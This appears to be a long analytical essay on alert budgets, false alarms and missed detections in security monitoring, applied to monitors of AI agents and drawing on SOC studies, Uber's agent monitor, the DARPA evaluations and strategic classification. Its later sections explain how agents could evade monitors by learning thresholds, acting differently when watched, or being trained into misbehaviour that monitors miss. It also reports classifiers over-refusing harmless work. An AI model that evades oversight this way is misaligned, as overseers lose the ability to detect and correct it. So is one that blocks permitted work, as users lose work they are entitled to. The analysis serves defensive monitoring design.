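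In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed about 116 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attempts. From 2020 a router blocked some sources automatically, so staff didn't read all the alerts. The network is also unusually open to outside researchers, which makes it a poor guide to a typical company.

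The network alerts, though numerous, could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that investigators confirmed in the same period. Counting alerts also somewhat exaggerates the number of separate cases, because a single attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, one compromised server produced 1,069 alerts of the same type.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 SOC employees whether real alarms from their own centre pointed to genuine security problems. The employees were correct in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. If the reviewers in the agent example recognised 83% of true alarms, they would act on about 4.3 of the 5.2 that reached them each day. This is only a rough estimate, because the study's 83% covers both true and false alarms.

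Neither study measures alarm fatigue, in which people respond less carefully because so many earlier alarms were false. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, cite a survey in which 71% of SOC professionals reported burnout. That result is about how people feel, and false alarms are only one possible cause. Alahmadi and colleagues mention earlier research that traced burnout to management practices such as judging analysts by their performance on set metrics.

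Some cases do look like fatigue. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, a new detection tool spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the tool. But measuring how many true alarms analysts miss because of false ones would take an experiment that varied the share of false alarms, and none of these studies did that. The workload is well measured, at least at one centre. It plausibly harms analysts' judgement, but how much is unknown.

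### False alarms from AI monitors in use

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that Uber ran for more than ten months to monitor employees' AI agents. It covered over 7,200 machines and processed more than 10,000 sessions a day. One language model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones. Human analysts labelled the sessions that reached their queue:

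- 34% were true positives, most often exposed credentials such as passwords and access keys.
- 17% were true positives without malice, mainly from Uber's own penetration testers, whose job is to attack the company's systems.
- 49% were false positives, largely from long and complicated sessions such as the analysis of a big codebase.

Precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether the testers count as true positives. Both are far better than the 0.8% in the agent example and close to Axelsson's limit. Li and colleagues warn against reading the 49% as an ordinary error rate, because many of those sessions were complex and the system passed them to an analyst as a precaution. That is a fair point about the system's quality, but each session still took an analyst's time, so it belongs in the alert budget.

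The 34% also combines exposed credentials, which were fairly common at Uber, with other kinds of attack that were extremely rare, so precision for the rare kinds could be much lower. These figures are also shares of alerts, so they can't be used to work out how many bad sessions raised no alert.

On a benchmark built by the same researchers, the system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks and detected 28 of 42 attacks. With a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which would mean over 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions a day. Three other detectors each flagged between 30 and 40 of the harmless tasks. At Uber's volume, those rates would produce over 1,000 false alarms a day.

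Even with this system, there were soon more alerts about credentials than people could review. Uber responded with an automatic check that looks for strings resembling secrets and blocks the prompt before it leaves the employee's machine. The check was right about 206 of the 212 distinct credentials it flagged, a precision of 97.2%. This is possible because credentials often have recognisable formats. Li and colleagues say that such checks fail when detecting an attack requires understanding the tools and the context.

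Anthropic's input and output classifiers also act automatically, blocking harmful exchanges with its Claude models, so a false positive denies a user an answer instead of taking up a reviewer's time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. For the next version, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of use, and about 1% extra computation. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives the overhead as 3.5%, but relative to the old system. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, the two figures seem consistent.

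A false-positive rate of 0.05% would fit the budget in the agent example if it applied to whole sessions, but a session can contain dozens of exchanges. If each of 30 exchanges had an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive, about 1.5% of harmless sessions would contain at least one.

Anthropic has chosen to accept more false positives on its newest models, so the 0.05% does not describe them either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that one known technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which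 affects everybody who writes code with the model.

Outside testers noticed the wide margin. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long agent work, and another evaluator reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The 35% figure is not a false-positive rate, because benchmarks contain far more such questions than ordinary use does and Anthropic meant to block some of them.

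Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in some areas. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier triggers about 85% less often on biology in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

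The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends partly on what happens after each one. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. The user gets a somewhat worse answer, which is less annoying than a refusal, and no reviewer has to read anything. An alarm that stops an agent halfway through a server migration is much more disruptive.

### Legitimate work that looks like an attack

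Many false alarms arise because attacks and ordinary work consist of the same actions. Backups copy files to other machines, administrators read password files, and penetration testers do everything attackers do, but with permission. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sold a kind of folding table. Every sale set off an alarm for database attacks because the product's name was also the command for deleting a database table.

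Legitimate work is harder to tell from misuse in biology. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Reading the request more carefully may not reveal the difference, which can lie in who is asking and whether they have permission.

A monitor can use this information if somebody supplies it. Suppose half of the 1,000 false alarms in the agent example come from security tests that the company has approved. If the monitor can check the list of approved tests, it avoids 500 false alarms without changing the threshold. At Uber, recognising every penetration test would have removed 17% of alerts and raised the share of malicious or harmful cases from 34% to 41% (34/83). Li and colleagues therefore conclude that their system needs to model "user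 personas", meaning what different kinds of employee normally do.

Their experiments give some evidence about which context matters. The second model in their system can look up a tool's source code, a library of known threats and the company's policies. Without the source code, detection on the benchmark fell from 67% to 57%, and the reported scores imply that false alarms rose from none to about five. Removing the policies made almost no difference, perhaps because most attacks in the benchmark broke obvious rules. None of the three sources told the model who the user was, so the experiments didn't test whether knowing the user's role helps.

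Anthropic also uses context about users. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company considers "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests, and it runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards.

Context of this kind has to be accurate and up to date. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Neither the analysts nor the networking team, who sat next to them, had known about the tool. Permission should also be specific. If a company exempts its penetration testers from monitoring altogether, it will miss an agent that strays outside an approved test, or an intruder who has stolen a tester's account. If the company instead records which actions are approved, on which machines and for which dates, it can avoid most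 of the same false alarms with less risk.

### Can AI reviewers remove the budget?

If people can read only 100 alarms a day, a company could have a language model read all 1,000 and pass on the worrying ones. Cost is unlikely to prevent this. In the benchmark tests of Li and colleagues, a session that went through both models cost $0.029 and took about 30 seconds. At that price, reviewing the 1,008 alarms in the agent example would cost about $29 a day. Even running the full system on all 100,000 sessions, at its average of $0.024 per session, would cost $2,400 a day. Prices vary with the model and the length of the session.

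The benefit depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the monitor. Suppose the reviewer also has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. It would forward 6.4 of the 8 true alarms and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones, raising precision from 0.8% to 39%. If it made the same errors as the monitor, it would forward all 1,008 and precision would stay at 0.8%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an older study of a related idea, found in simulations that a rule for waiting before acting on an alarm did better than several common policies. Waiting works less well when an agent can send a file out of the company in seconds.

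Some evidence suggests that two AI stages can make different errors. Anthropic found that a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, and a classifier, which reads the text, each caught things the other missed. But those two have different inputs, while two language models that read the same trace are missing the same information. If the trace doesn't show that a test was approved, both may flag the tester, and a more capable reviewer won't necessarily do better.

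Using two models that make different errors also means missing more attacks, because both models must flag a session before it reaches a person. When Li and colleagues removed the screening model and sent every session to the second model, detection rose from 67% to 81% because the second model caught attacks that the screening model had been discarding. False alarms rose from none to two.

An AI reviewer therefore lets a monitor raise more alerts, but there is still a limit. People have to judge the alerts the reviewer passes on, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that this can take expertise in the agent's field as well as in handling alerts. People also have to check a sample of the alerts it dismisses to estimate how many were real.

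A good reviewer can still bring a large gain. If it dismisses 90% of false alarms and keeps 90% of true ones, the company can leave its threshold at 2.33. About 107 alarms a day would reach people, slightly over the budget, and 7.2 of them would be true, compared with 5.2 at the higher threshold. About 18% of cases of the new behaviour would reach a person, instead of 5%, if the reviewer recognises them as readily as it does known attacks. If the reviewer learned from the same attacks as the monitor and keeps only a quarter of the new cases, the share falls back to 5%.

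## How much do signature lists miss when an attack is new?

A monitor that gives suspicion scores raises false alarms because some harmless sessions look suspicious. A signature taken from a known attack can be so specific that harmless sessions almost never contain it, so a list of good signatures uses little of an alert budget. But a new attack may match nothing on the list. Security researchers have measured how often this happens, including in two large evaluations of intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999.

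### From a captured attack to a rule

A signature usually starts with a copy of an attack, such as a malicious file, a recording of network traffic or published attack code. An analyst looks for something that appears in every copy but rarely in harmless data. Suppose a malicious program sends the text "job-ready-77" to an outside server each time it starts. The analyst writes a rule that raises an alarm when that text leaves the network, and tests it on recordings of harmless traffic. If the rule raises few false alarms, the analyst adds it to a published rule set that other organisations can download. Publishers leave some rules off by default because the attack is out of date or the rule raises too many false alarms.

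A long, unusual string is very unlikely to appear by chance. In random data, the chance that 12 particular bytes appear at a given position is 1 in 256¹², or about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸. The simulated network in the 1999 evaluation carried about 411 million bytes a day, so if those bytes were random, an accidental match would happen about once in 2 × 10²⁰ days. Real traffic isn't random, though, and an ordinary phrase makes a much worse signature because it is more likely to match harmless traffic, as the analyst with the folding-table customer found.

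Signatures also take little compute to check, because software can compare traffic with thousands of strings in one pass, without running a language model. Each rule belongs to a particular attack, so a reviewer who sees the alarm knows what to look for.

### What a pattern can match

A signature catches a new attack only if the attack contains the pattern the signature looks for. The narrowest pattern is a file hash, a short code computed from the whole contents of a file. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, so the signature matches only one exact file. A string such as "job-ready-77" is a little broader, since it also catches later versions of the program that send the same text. An unrelated program that does the same damage will have a different hash and send different text, so both signatures will miss it.

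A rule can instead match something the attacker has to do. In the disk-space session from the first section, the agent read a file of passwords and then sent data to an outside address. Anyone who steals passwords from that server over the network has to do both, whichever commands they use. A rule that matches this pair of steps should catch many thefts that its writer never saw. It will also match a legitimate backup, so the extra coverage lowers precision somewhat.

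Noel, Wijesekera and Youman, in *Modern Intrusion Detection, Data Mining, and Degrees of Attack Guilt*, describe USTAT, an early tool built on this idea at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It models a break-in as a series of changes that take a computer from a safe state to a compromised one, and it tracks only the actions that must occur for the break-in to succeed. Somebody still has to know that series in advance, and if an attacker reaches the compromised state by a different one, USTAT has no pattern to match it against.

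### The DARPA evaluations

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they could not share real traffic for privacy and security reasons, so they built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing websites and logging in to other machines.

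Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled, then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled data containing 120 attacks. Some of these attacks were of types that did not appear in the training data, including four that Lincoln Laboratory had invented for the evaluation.

The main comparison allowed each system 10 false alarms a day. The network had about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so this was a false-positive rate of about 0.015%, six times stricter than the 0.09% that the company in the previous section needed. The table gives the results for the best systems, from *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues. "Old" attacks are of types that were in the training data.

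| Category | What the attacker does | Old attacks detected | New attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Disrupts a machine or service | about 80% | under 25% |
| Remote to local | Gets into a machine without having an account | about 80% | under 25% |
| User to root | Turns an ordinary account into full control | over 60% | over 60% |
| Probe | Scans the network for weak points | over 60% | over 60% |

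The systems were poor at detecting new attacks in only two of the four categories, and the reason fits the distinction between surface and necessary steps. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different flaws from the old ones, but many used the same remote login service and ended by opening a command line with full privileges, which had a recognisable prompt that the systems had learned to detect. The new probes used the same protocols as the old ones and also contacted many machines in a short time. In the other two categories, the new attacks used different services and mechanisms. One sent roughly 10,000 identical messages to a single user within a few seconds. Lippmann and colleagues thought it should have been fairly easy to detect, but the three best all-round systems missed it.

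The best system overall detected about 75% of the 120 attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. It found almost all of the old attacks but missed many of the new ones, which a buyer could not tell from the overall percentage.

Signatures can also be imprecise. Lippmann and colleagues tested a simple system that counted 30 suspicious keywords, such as "passwd" and "permission denied", in each session. It caught fewer than 30% of user-to-root attacks even when allowed 500 false alarms a day, whereas the two best research systems caught 60% to 70% with fewer than four. The keyword system performed about as well as those two only after researchers had both added keywords for specific attacks and trained it on the labelled data.

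The 1999 evaluation focused on new attacks. Eight groups took part, and some attacks now targeted Windows machines. Only one of the three weeks of training data contained attacks, but the groups also trained their systems on the 1998 data, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. At no more than 10 false alarms a day, the best system in each category detected an average of 72% of old, non-stealthy attacks and 19% of new attacks. This time, detection rates were lower for new attacks in all four categories. The results by category are rough because there were only 45 new attacks, including just four new probes. No system detected any instance of 10 of the 58 attack types.

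A larger alert budget would hardly have helped. Apart from some anomaly detectors, almost all the systems had reached their highest detection rate by 10 false alarms a day. In 1998, too, detection of new attacks in the two weak categories stayed below 25% even at high false-alarm rates. In the second section's model, new behaviour scored slightly higher than harmless work, and a low enough threshold caught half of it. But a session that matches no signature scores zero, like nearly all harmless sessions, so no threshold can separate them and the company would gain nothing by hiring more reviewers.

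The groups reviewed the attacks they had missed to find the causes. Sometimes nobody had written a rule for the attack, or a rule for an older version was too narrow. Some rules for probes had thresholds set for the scans their writers had in mind, so they missed other scans that gathered as much information. In other cases the system did not monitor the protocol the attack used, or did not examine it in enough detail. Many of these gaps were easy to close afterwards. A later analysis found that attack-specific signatures could detect all but two of the Windows attacks with far fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

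Detection also depends on where a system gets its data. For 1999, the evaluators redesigned most of the older user-to-root attacks to leave less evidence in network traffic, and systems that read only the traffic detected far fewer of them. Systems that read the audit log of the attacked Solaris machine, where the operating system records what programs do, still detected them accurately. There were only six such attacks on that machine, but the result makes sense because an attacker has to act on the machine itself to take full control of it.

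### What survives McHugh's criticism

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that the evaluators had never shown that their artificial traffic caused false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry many odd but harmless packets, often from badly written software. McHugh also estimated that traffic on the simulated base averaged a few tens of kilobits per second, while traffic in a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. On a busy network, the number of false alarms a day could be 10 to 100 times higher, so a system that stayed within the limit of 10 in the test might raise hundreds.

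The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Scans are by far the most common hostile activity on real networks, but the 1998 data contained fewer scans than denial-of-service or user-to-root attacks. An overall detection rate such as 75% is therefore a poor guide to what a real site would experience. McHugh also objected to using the keyword system to represent commercial products, which were more sophisticated.

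Many of the 1999 misses resulted from deliberate omissions, since the research groups had been told to concentrate on methods rather than on covering every protocol. A finished product would presumably have covered more, so the 19% may be too low an estimate for commercial systems of the time.

Even so, McHugh accepted that both evaluations showed that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks. An anonymous reviewer of the article pointed out that this result hardly depends on the background traffic, the test network or the scoring. That seems right, because a rule that fails to match an attack on a quiet network will also fail on a busy one. McHugh's only complaint about this finding was that the evaluators could have obtained it with much less work.

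### Snort and attacks its rules did not know

Noel and colleagues write that the commercial tools of the time could detect only attacks that matched one of their signatures, which is true almost by definition. An attack can still match a signature even if it is new to the people who wrote the signatures.

In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) launched 356 severe attacks against Snort, a widely used open-source intrusion detector, deliberately running it with an old official rule set. In principle, 173 of the attacks were already known when the rules came out, and the other 183 were "zero-days", meaning they were still unknown. Snort detected 54% of the known attacks and 17% of the zero-days.

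The unknown attacks that Snort caught shared features with earlier ones. Some requested files or commands that the rule writers already regarded as sensitive. Others interacted with a login mechanism or contained a long run of "do nothing" instructions, a familiar sign of code that tries to take over a program. Holm gave a conservative estimate of 8.2%, down from the original 17%, after considering how prone the rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could avoid them. That is about 15 of the 183 unknown attacks instead of about 31.

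Snort's rule writers have noticed the same overlap. Esler (2013), who worked at Sourcefire, the company then behind Snort, wrote on the Snort mailing list that they "quite often" came across a vulnerability that an existing rule already covered. They then only added a reference for it to that rule. He gave no count, and a vendor has some reason to describe its product favourably.

In Holm's test, Snort detected 17% of unknown attacks and 54% of known ones, so its rate for unknown attacks was about a third of its rate for known ones. In the 1999 evaluation, the rates were 19% and 72%, a ratio of about a quarter. The attacks and detectors were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence, but in both cases the detectors caught far fewer unknown attacks and still caught some. Holm's test also shows that a rule set can miss many known attacks. If nine in ten attacks on a site were of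 known kinds, Snort would detect about 50% of all attacks at Holm's rates, and most of the attacks it missed would be known ones.

### Anomaly detection

An alternative is anomaly detection, which models normal activity and raises an alarm when something departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. Noel and colleagues call the model of expected behaviour a "profile". A profile might record which programs a user normally runs, when they log in and how much data they send.

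One anomaly detector in the 1998 evaluation used a neural network to learn the normal sequences of programs' requests to the operating system. It detected all 22 user-to-root attacks on the Solaris machine, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. Two rule-based systems detected 77% and 91% of the same attacks, with less than one false alarm a day. The anomaly detector caught more attacks, but each extra detection took much more reviewer time.

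Mahoney's *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies* later reported detecting 75% of new attacks by unauthorised users in the 1999 data, at 10 false alarms a day. Mahoney qualified this result, and it can't be fairly compared with the 19% figure because the two cover different sets of attacks. McHugh's criticism also applies more strongly to this result, because background traffic hardly affects whether a signature matches an attack, whereas an anomaly detector is trained entirely on that traffic. If the simulated traffic is unusually regular, attacks will stand out more than they would on a real network.

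In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detectors despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. Errors also matter more in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious harm. Normal network traffic is also extremely varied, and even basic properties such as data volume and connection length can change a great deal over short periods.

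Sommer and Paxson's other main reason was the gap between "unusual" and "harmful", which they called a semantic gap. An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack, and that often depends on what the organisation allows. Noel and colleagues similarly note that a departure from the profile of normal behaviour may just be new behaviour that belongs in it.

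At the company with 100,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them bad, a detector that caught all 10 bad sessions could flag only 10 of the 99,990 harmless ones if half of its alarms were to be true. More than 10 people a day will probably make a harmless request that no one has made before, so a detector that flagged every new kind of request would probably exceed that limit.

The gap is narrower where normal activity follows strict rules. Roesch (2004), who created Snort, wrote that the products then sold as "zero day protection" relied mainly on rate thresholds and detecting traffic that departs from a protocol. A protocol has a written specification, so a departure is fairly well defined. A rate threshold could also catch the 10,000 identical messages from 1998, because hardly anyone sends that many in a few seconds.

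### Signature lists for AI agents

The closest equivalent to a signature list for an AI agent is a command blocklist, which stops the agent or raises an alarm when it tries to run a listed command. Such a list is quick, needs few resources and is easy to understand. But if it contains a command that deletes a database, it won't catch the agent deleting the same database through a cloud provider's web page. This can happen without any attempt at concealment, because the agent may have found the web page more convenient.

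Pattern rules on tool calls, such as the YARA rules of Ben-Levi and colleagues, can do better because they can cover several steps and more than one tool. For example, a team could write a rule that flags any session in which an agent reads a credentials file and then sends data outside the company. Holm's results suggest that rules about sensitive files are worth writing, since attacks that differ in other ways may target the same files.

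The problem with thresholds also applies to blocklists and pattern rules. If a session matches no rule, the team can't catch it by lowering a threshold or hiring more reviewers. Unmonitored protocols cause misses for every kind of monitor. If a company gives its agent a calendar tool but leaves calendar invitations out of the trace, even an excellent monitor can't detect a leak through an invitation.

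A monitor prompt that lists known misbehaviours is like a signature list, but looser. A language model can recognise behaviour without an exact match, so a prompt that mentions "sending passwords outside the company" may also lead it to flag a leaked customer list. The 19% from 1999 and the 17% from Holm's test are therefore poor guides to how much such a monitor would miss. The list could still do harm if it made the monitor more likely to miss behaviour that isn't on it. High scores on agent benchmarks aren't enough to show that a monitor catches new attacks, because some benchmarks repeat a fixed attack string that a monitor can recognise.

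Anomaly detection probably suits some agents much better than others. An agent that only matches invoices to payments has a narrow routine, so a team could reasonably investigate any session where it opens a command line. A general coding agent works on different projects for different people, and it may install new software or contact an unfamiliar server several times a day. For that agent, Sommer and Paxson's objections apply at least as strongly as they did to network traffic. A team could build separate profiles for different kinds of users, much as Li and colleagues proposed at Uber, but it would have to update them as people's work changed.

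## What changes when the watched party can adapt to the threshold?

The attacks in the DARPA evaluations and in Holm's test did not adapt to the detectors, but real attackers can change their behaviour once they know the alarm threshold. US banks have dealt with this problem for about fifty years, because they must report cash transactions above a published amount.

### The $10,000 line

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US financial institutions to report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972. By the mid-1980s, criminals were avoiding the reports by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives an example in its ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days. Congress made structuring a crime in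 1986. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

The government also began to monitor transactions below the reporting threshold. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the agency that investigates federal spending for Congress, explains that since 1987 banks have had to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day. Banks must also file a separate report on any customer who seems to be splitting transactions to stay under the threshold (structuring). In 2023 they filed over 500,000 of these reports, along with about 21 million routine reports of transactions above $10,000.

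Those 500,000 reports record suspicions, so they are weak evidence of how many people structure. A better method is to compare the number of transactions just below a threshold with the number expected if the threshold had no effect. At some cryptocurrency exchanges that screen transactions above a fixed amount, dollar trades cluster within $70 below that amount, though the results for euros and yen are mixed. *Searching for Smurfs* applied a similar test to a large Danish bank whose alert thresholds are secret. In simulations, the test could detect structuring in as few as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions. The test found none in the bank's real data, and so no sign that the thresholds had leaked. But launderers who stayed far below every plausible threshold would not have produced a cluster.

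How much people structure also depends on their alternatives. When many cash businesses closed in spring 2020, US banks reported significantly more structuring. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) suggests that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with those businesses' takings and then had to deposit it in more noticeable ways.

Investigators came to treat deposits just below the reporting threshold as grounds for seizing money. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, found that Internal Revenue Service agents relied mainly on deposit patterns and usually interviewed the owners only after the seizure. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered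 them. The government kept $17.1 million from 231 cases in which the money came from a legal source.

ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports that 83% of the investigations in the audit's sample involved legal money and no tax violation, while 9.4% involved illegal activity or illegal sources of funds. Structuring is a crime even when the money is legal, so not all of the 83% were false alarms in the legal sense. But the reporting rule exists to help find other crimes, and bank staff told GAO that some customers split deposits because they don't want to hand over personal information.

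In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing money from legal sources for structuring, except in unusual cases. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring, whether the money came from legal or illegal sources, had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and then dropped to 22 in 2015.

### Moving at a cost

Two papers model this kind of contest mathematically. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spam filter and a spammer who alters a message only if the gain from getting it through exceeds the cost of altering it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a more general game in which one player publishes a rule and the other, having seen it, may pay to change how they appear. Its example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books at home, which parents can buy.

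The idea is easiest to see with a single suspicion score. Suppose a session would naturally score s, and the threshold is t. Whoever controls the session gains g by avoiding an alarm and pays c for each unit by which they lower the score, without doing any less harm. Getting just below the line costs about c × (s − t), so it is worthwhile when

c × (s − t) < g, or s < t + g/c.

Everyone within g/c above the threshold therefore moves below it, and the monitor catches only those who started further out.

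In the second section's model, known attacks had a mean score of 4, and a threshold of 3.09 caught 82% of them. If g/c is 1, that threshold catches only the attacks that would naturally have scored 4.09 or more, which is 46% of them. The team can lower the threshold by g/c in advance, to 2.09. Attacks that would naturally have scored between 2.09 and 3.09 still escape, but those above 3.09 are too far above the new threshold to escape, so detection returns to 82%.

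| g/c | Known attacks caught with the line at 3.09 | Line that restores 82% | False alarms per 10,000 harmless sessions at the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 3.09 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 2.59 | 48 |
| 1 | 46% | 2.09 | 183 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.09 | 1,379 |

At the company with 100,000 sessions a day, the lower threshold of 2.09 would produce about 1,800 false alarms a day, but reviewers can examine only 100 alarms. If the attackers don't adapt, the lower threshold would at least catch 97% of known attacks.

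The table assumes that harmless users stay where they are, whereas everybody can move in the game of Hardt and colleagues. If moving were as hard for harmless users as for attackers, and benefited them as much, those between 2.09 and 3.09 would also move below the new line, and false alarms would fall back to 10. But about 173 harmless users in every 10,000 would have changed their work just to avoid an alarm. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts such effort by people who deserved to pass anyway as a harm caused by the system. In practice, most harmless users of an agent don't know what triggers its monitor, so the table is probably closer to the truth.

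### What a defender gains by planning ahead

Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A standard filter, which judged each message by its words, caught 80% of the spam and blocked two legitimate messages. They then let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message. The standard filter caught none of the altered spam but still blocked only two legitimate messages, so a team that monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the failure.

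They also built a filter designed for a spammer who adapts. For each message, it estimates how likely it is that a spammer started with more obvious spam and altered it with the least effort needed to get past the standard filter. This filter caught 81% of the altered spam and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the standard filter caught 15% and the new one 66%.

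These results are close to a best case, because the new filter knew the spammer's costs exactly and the spammer did not expect the filter to change. When both sides could keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, though it was always better than a standard filter's.

Hardt and colleagues give conditions under which a defender can find a nearly optimal rule. Suppose each possible appearance has a difficulty score, and moving to a more difficult one takes effort equal to the difference in scores. The best rule is then a threshold on that score. Their algorithm tries many thresholds, works out who would end up on each side after everyone had moved, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. When the effort follows a more complicated pattern, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best rule, assuming the computer science conjecture that P and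 NP differ is true. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related result, that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is hard in general. A monitoring team should therefore expect to settle for a decent rule, especially since it will also be guessing how much effort each move takes.

### Where the pressure on an AI monitor comes from

A person who steers an agent from outside can try something, see whether the system blocks it, and try again. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions. But each attempt may set off an alarm, and a series of blocked attempts from one account is itself suspicious. How much the person learns depends partly on how the system responds. They find out about an automatic block within seconds, but if an alarm goes only to a reviewer, they may learn nothing until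 somebody closes the account.

The agent itself may also take the monitor into account. In some experiments, language models have behaved differently when they had reason to think they were being watched or tested. An agent that can read about its monitor, as some of OpenAI's internal coding agents reportedly could, may not need to probe it, so the defender may see no run of failed attempts. The cost c could also be low for an agent, since doing a task another way may take only a few more steps. But all this applies only if the agent is trying to avoid the alarm, and most agents presumably aren't in most sessions.

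Researchers have found that a model trained with a penalty for flagged behaviour can learn to misbehave in ways that the monitor does not flag. This can happen without the model intending to evade the monitor or knowing that it exists.

Suppose 1,000 training sessions include 50 bad ones, and the monitor flags 40 of them. If training replaces every kind of behaviour that the monitor flags with harmless work, 10 bad sessions remain. The agent now misbehaves a fifth as often, but the monitor misses all 10 of those sessions. Its detection rate has fallen from 80% to zero, and its alarm count is the same as for an agent that never misbehaves. If the missed behaviour also earns more reward than honest work, training will make it more common. Once more than 50 sessions in 1,000 are bad, the agent misbehaves more often than it did when training began, without triggering any alarms.

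A company can create the same pressure without training on the verdicts. If it tests ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it may pick the one that misbehaves least or the one whose misbehaviour the monitor is worst at recognising. The effect should be weaker, because choosing among ten versions gives far fewer chances to select for evasion than thousands of training steps do. In both cases, the team has used the monitor to improve the agent and can no longer rely on the same monitor to measure the improvement.

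### Secrecy and features that are costly to change

The easiest response is to keep the threshold secret. The Danish result is consistent with secrecy working, and someone who doesn't know the threshold must either risk crossing it or stay further below it than necessary. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions, though they accept that a good rule may still depend on secrecy in some cases. Secrecy gives no protection when the company trains the agent on the monitor's verdicts, since each verdict carries information about the threshold. A team that relies on secrecy should also test the monitor against a red team that knows the threshold, to find out how it performs once the secret is out.

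Another response is to base the score on features that are harder to change, which raises c. Doubling c halves g/c, which in the model would bring detection from 46% back to 66% with the threshold still at 3.09 and no extra false alarms. This assumes that the new features separate attacks from harmless work as well as the old ones did.

Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier designed to anticipate adaptation on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. The researchers assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words and capital letters, but that changing links or phone numbers would hurt them ten times as much, because removing these loses the customers the message was meant to bring in. These assumptions were rough judgements, but when the researchers simulated spammers who didn't match them, the classifier still beat a standard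 one, even when the spammers adapted only slightly. Because the adaptation was simulated, the experiment does not show how real spammers would have responded.

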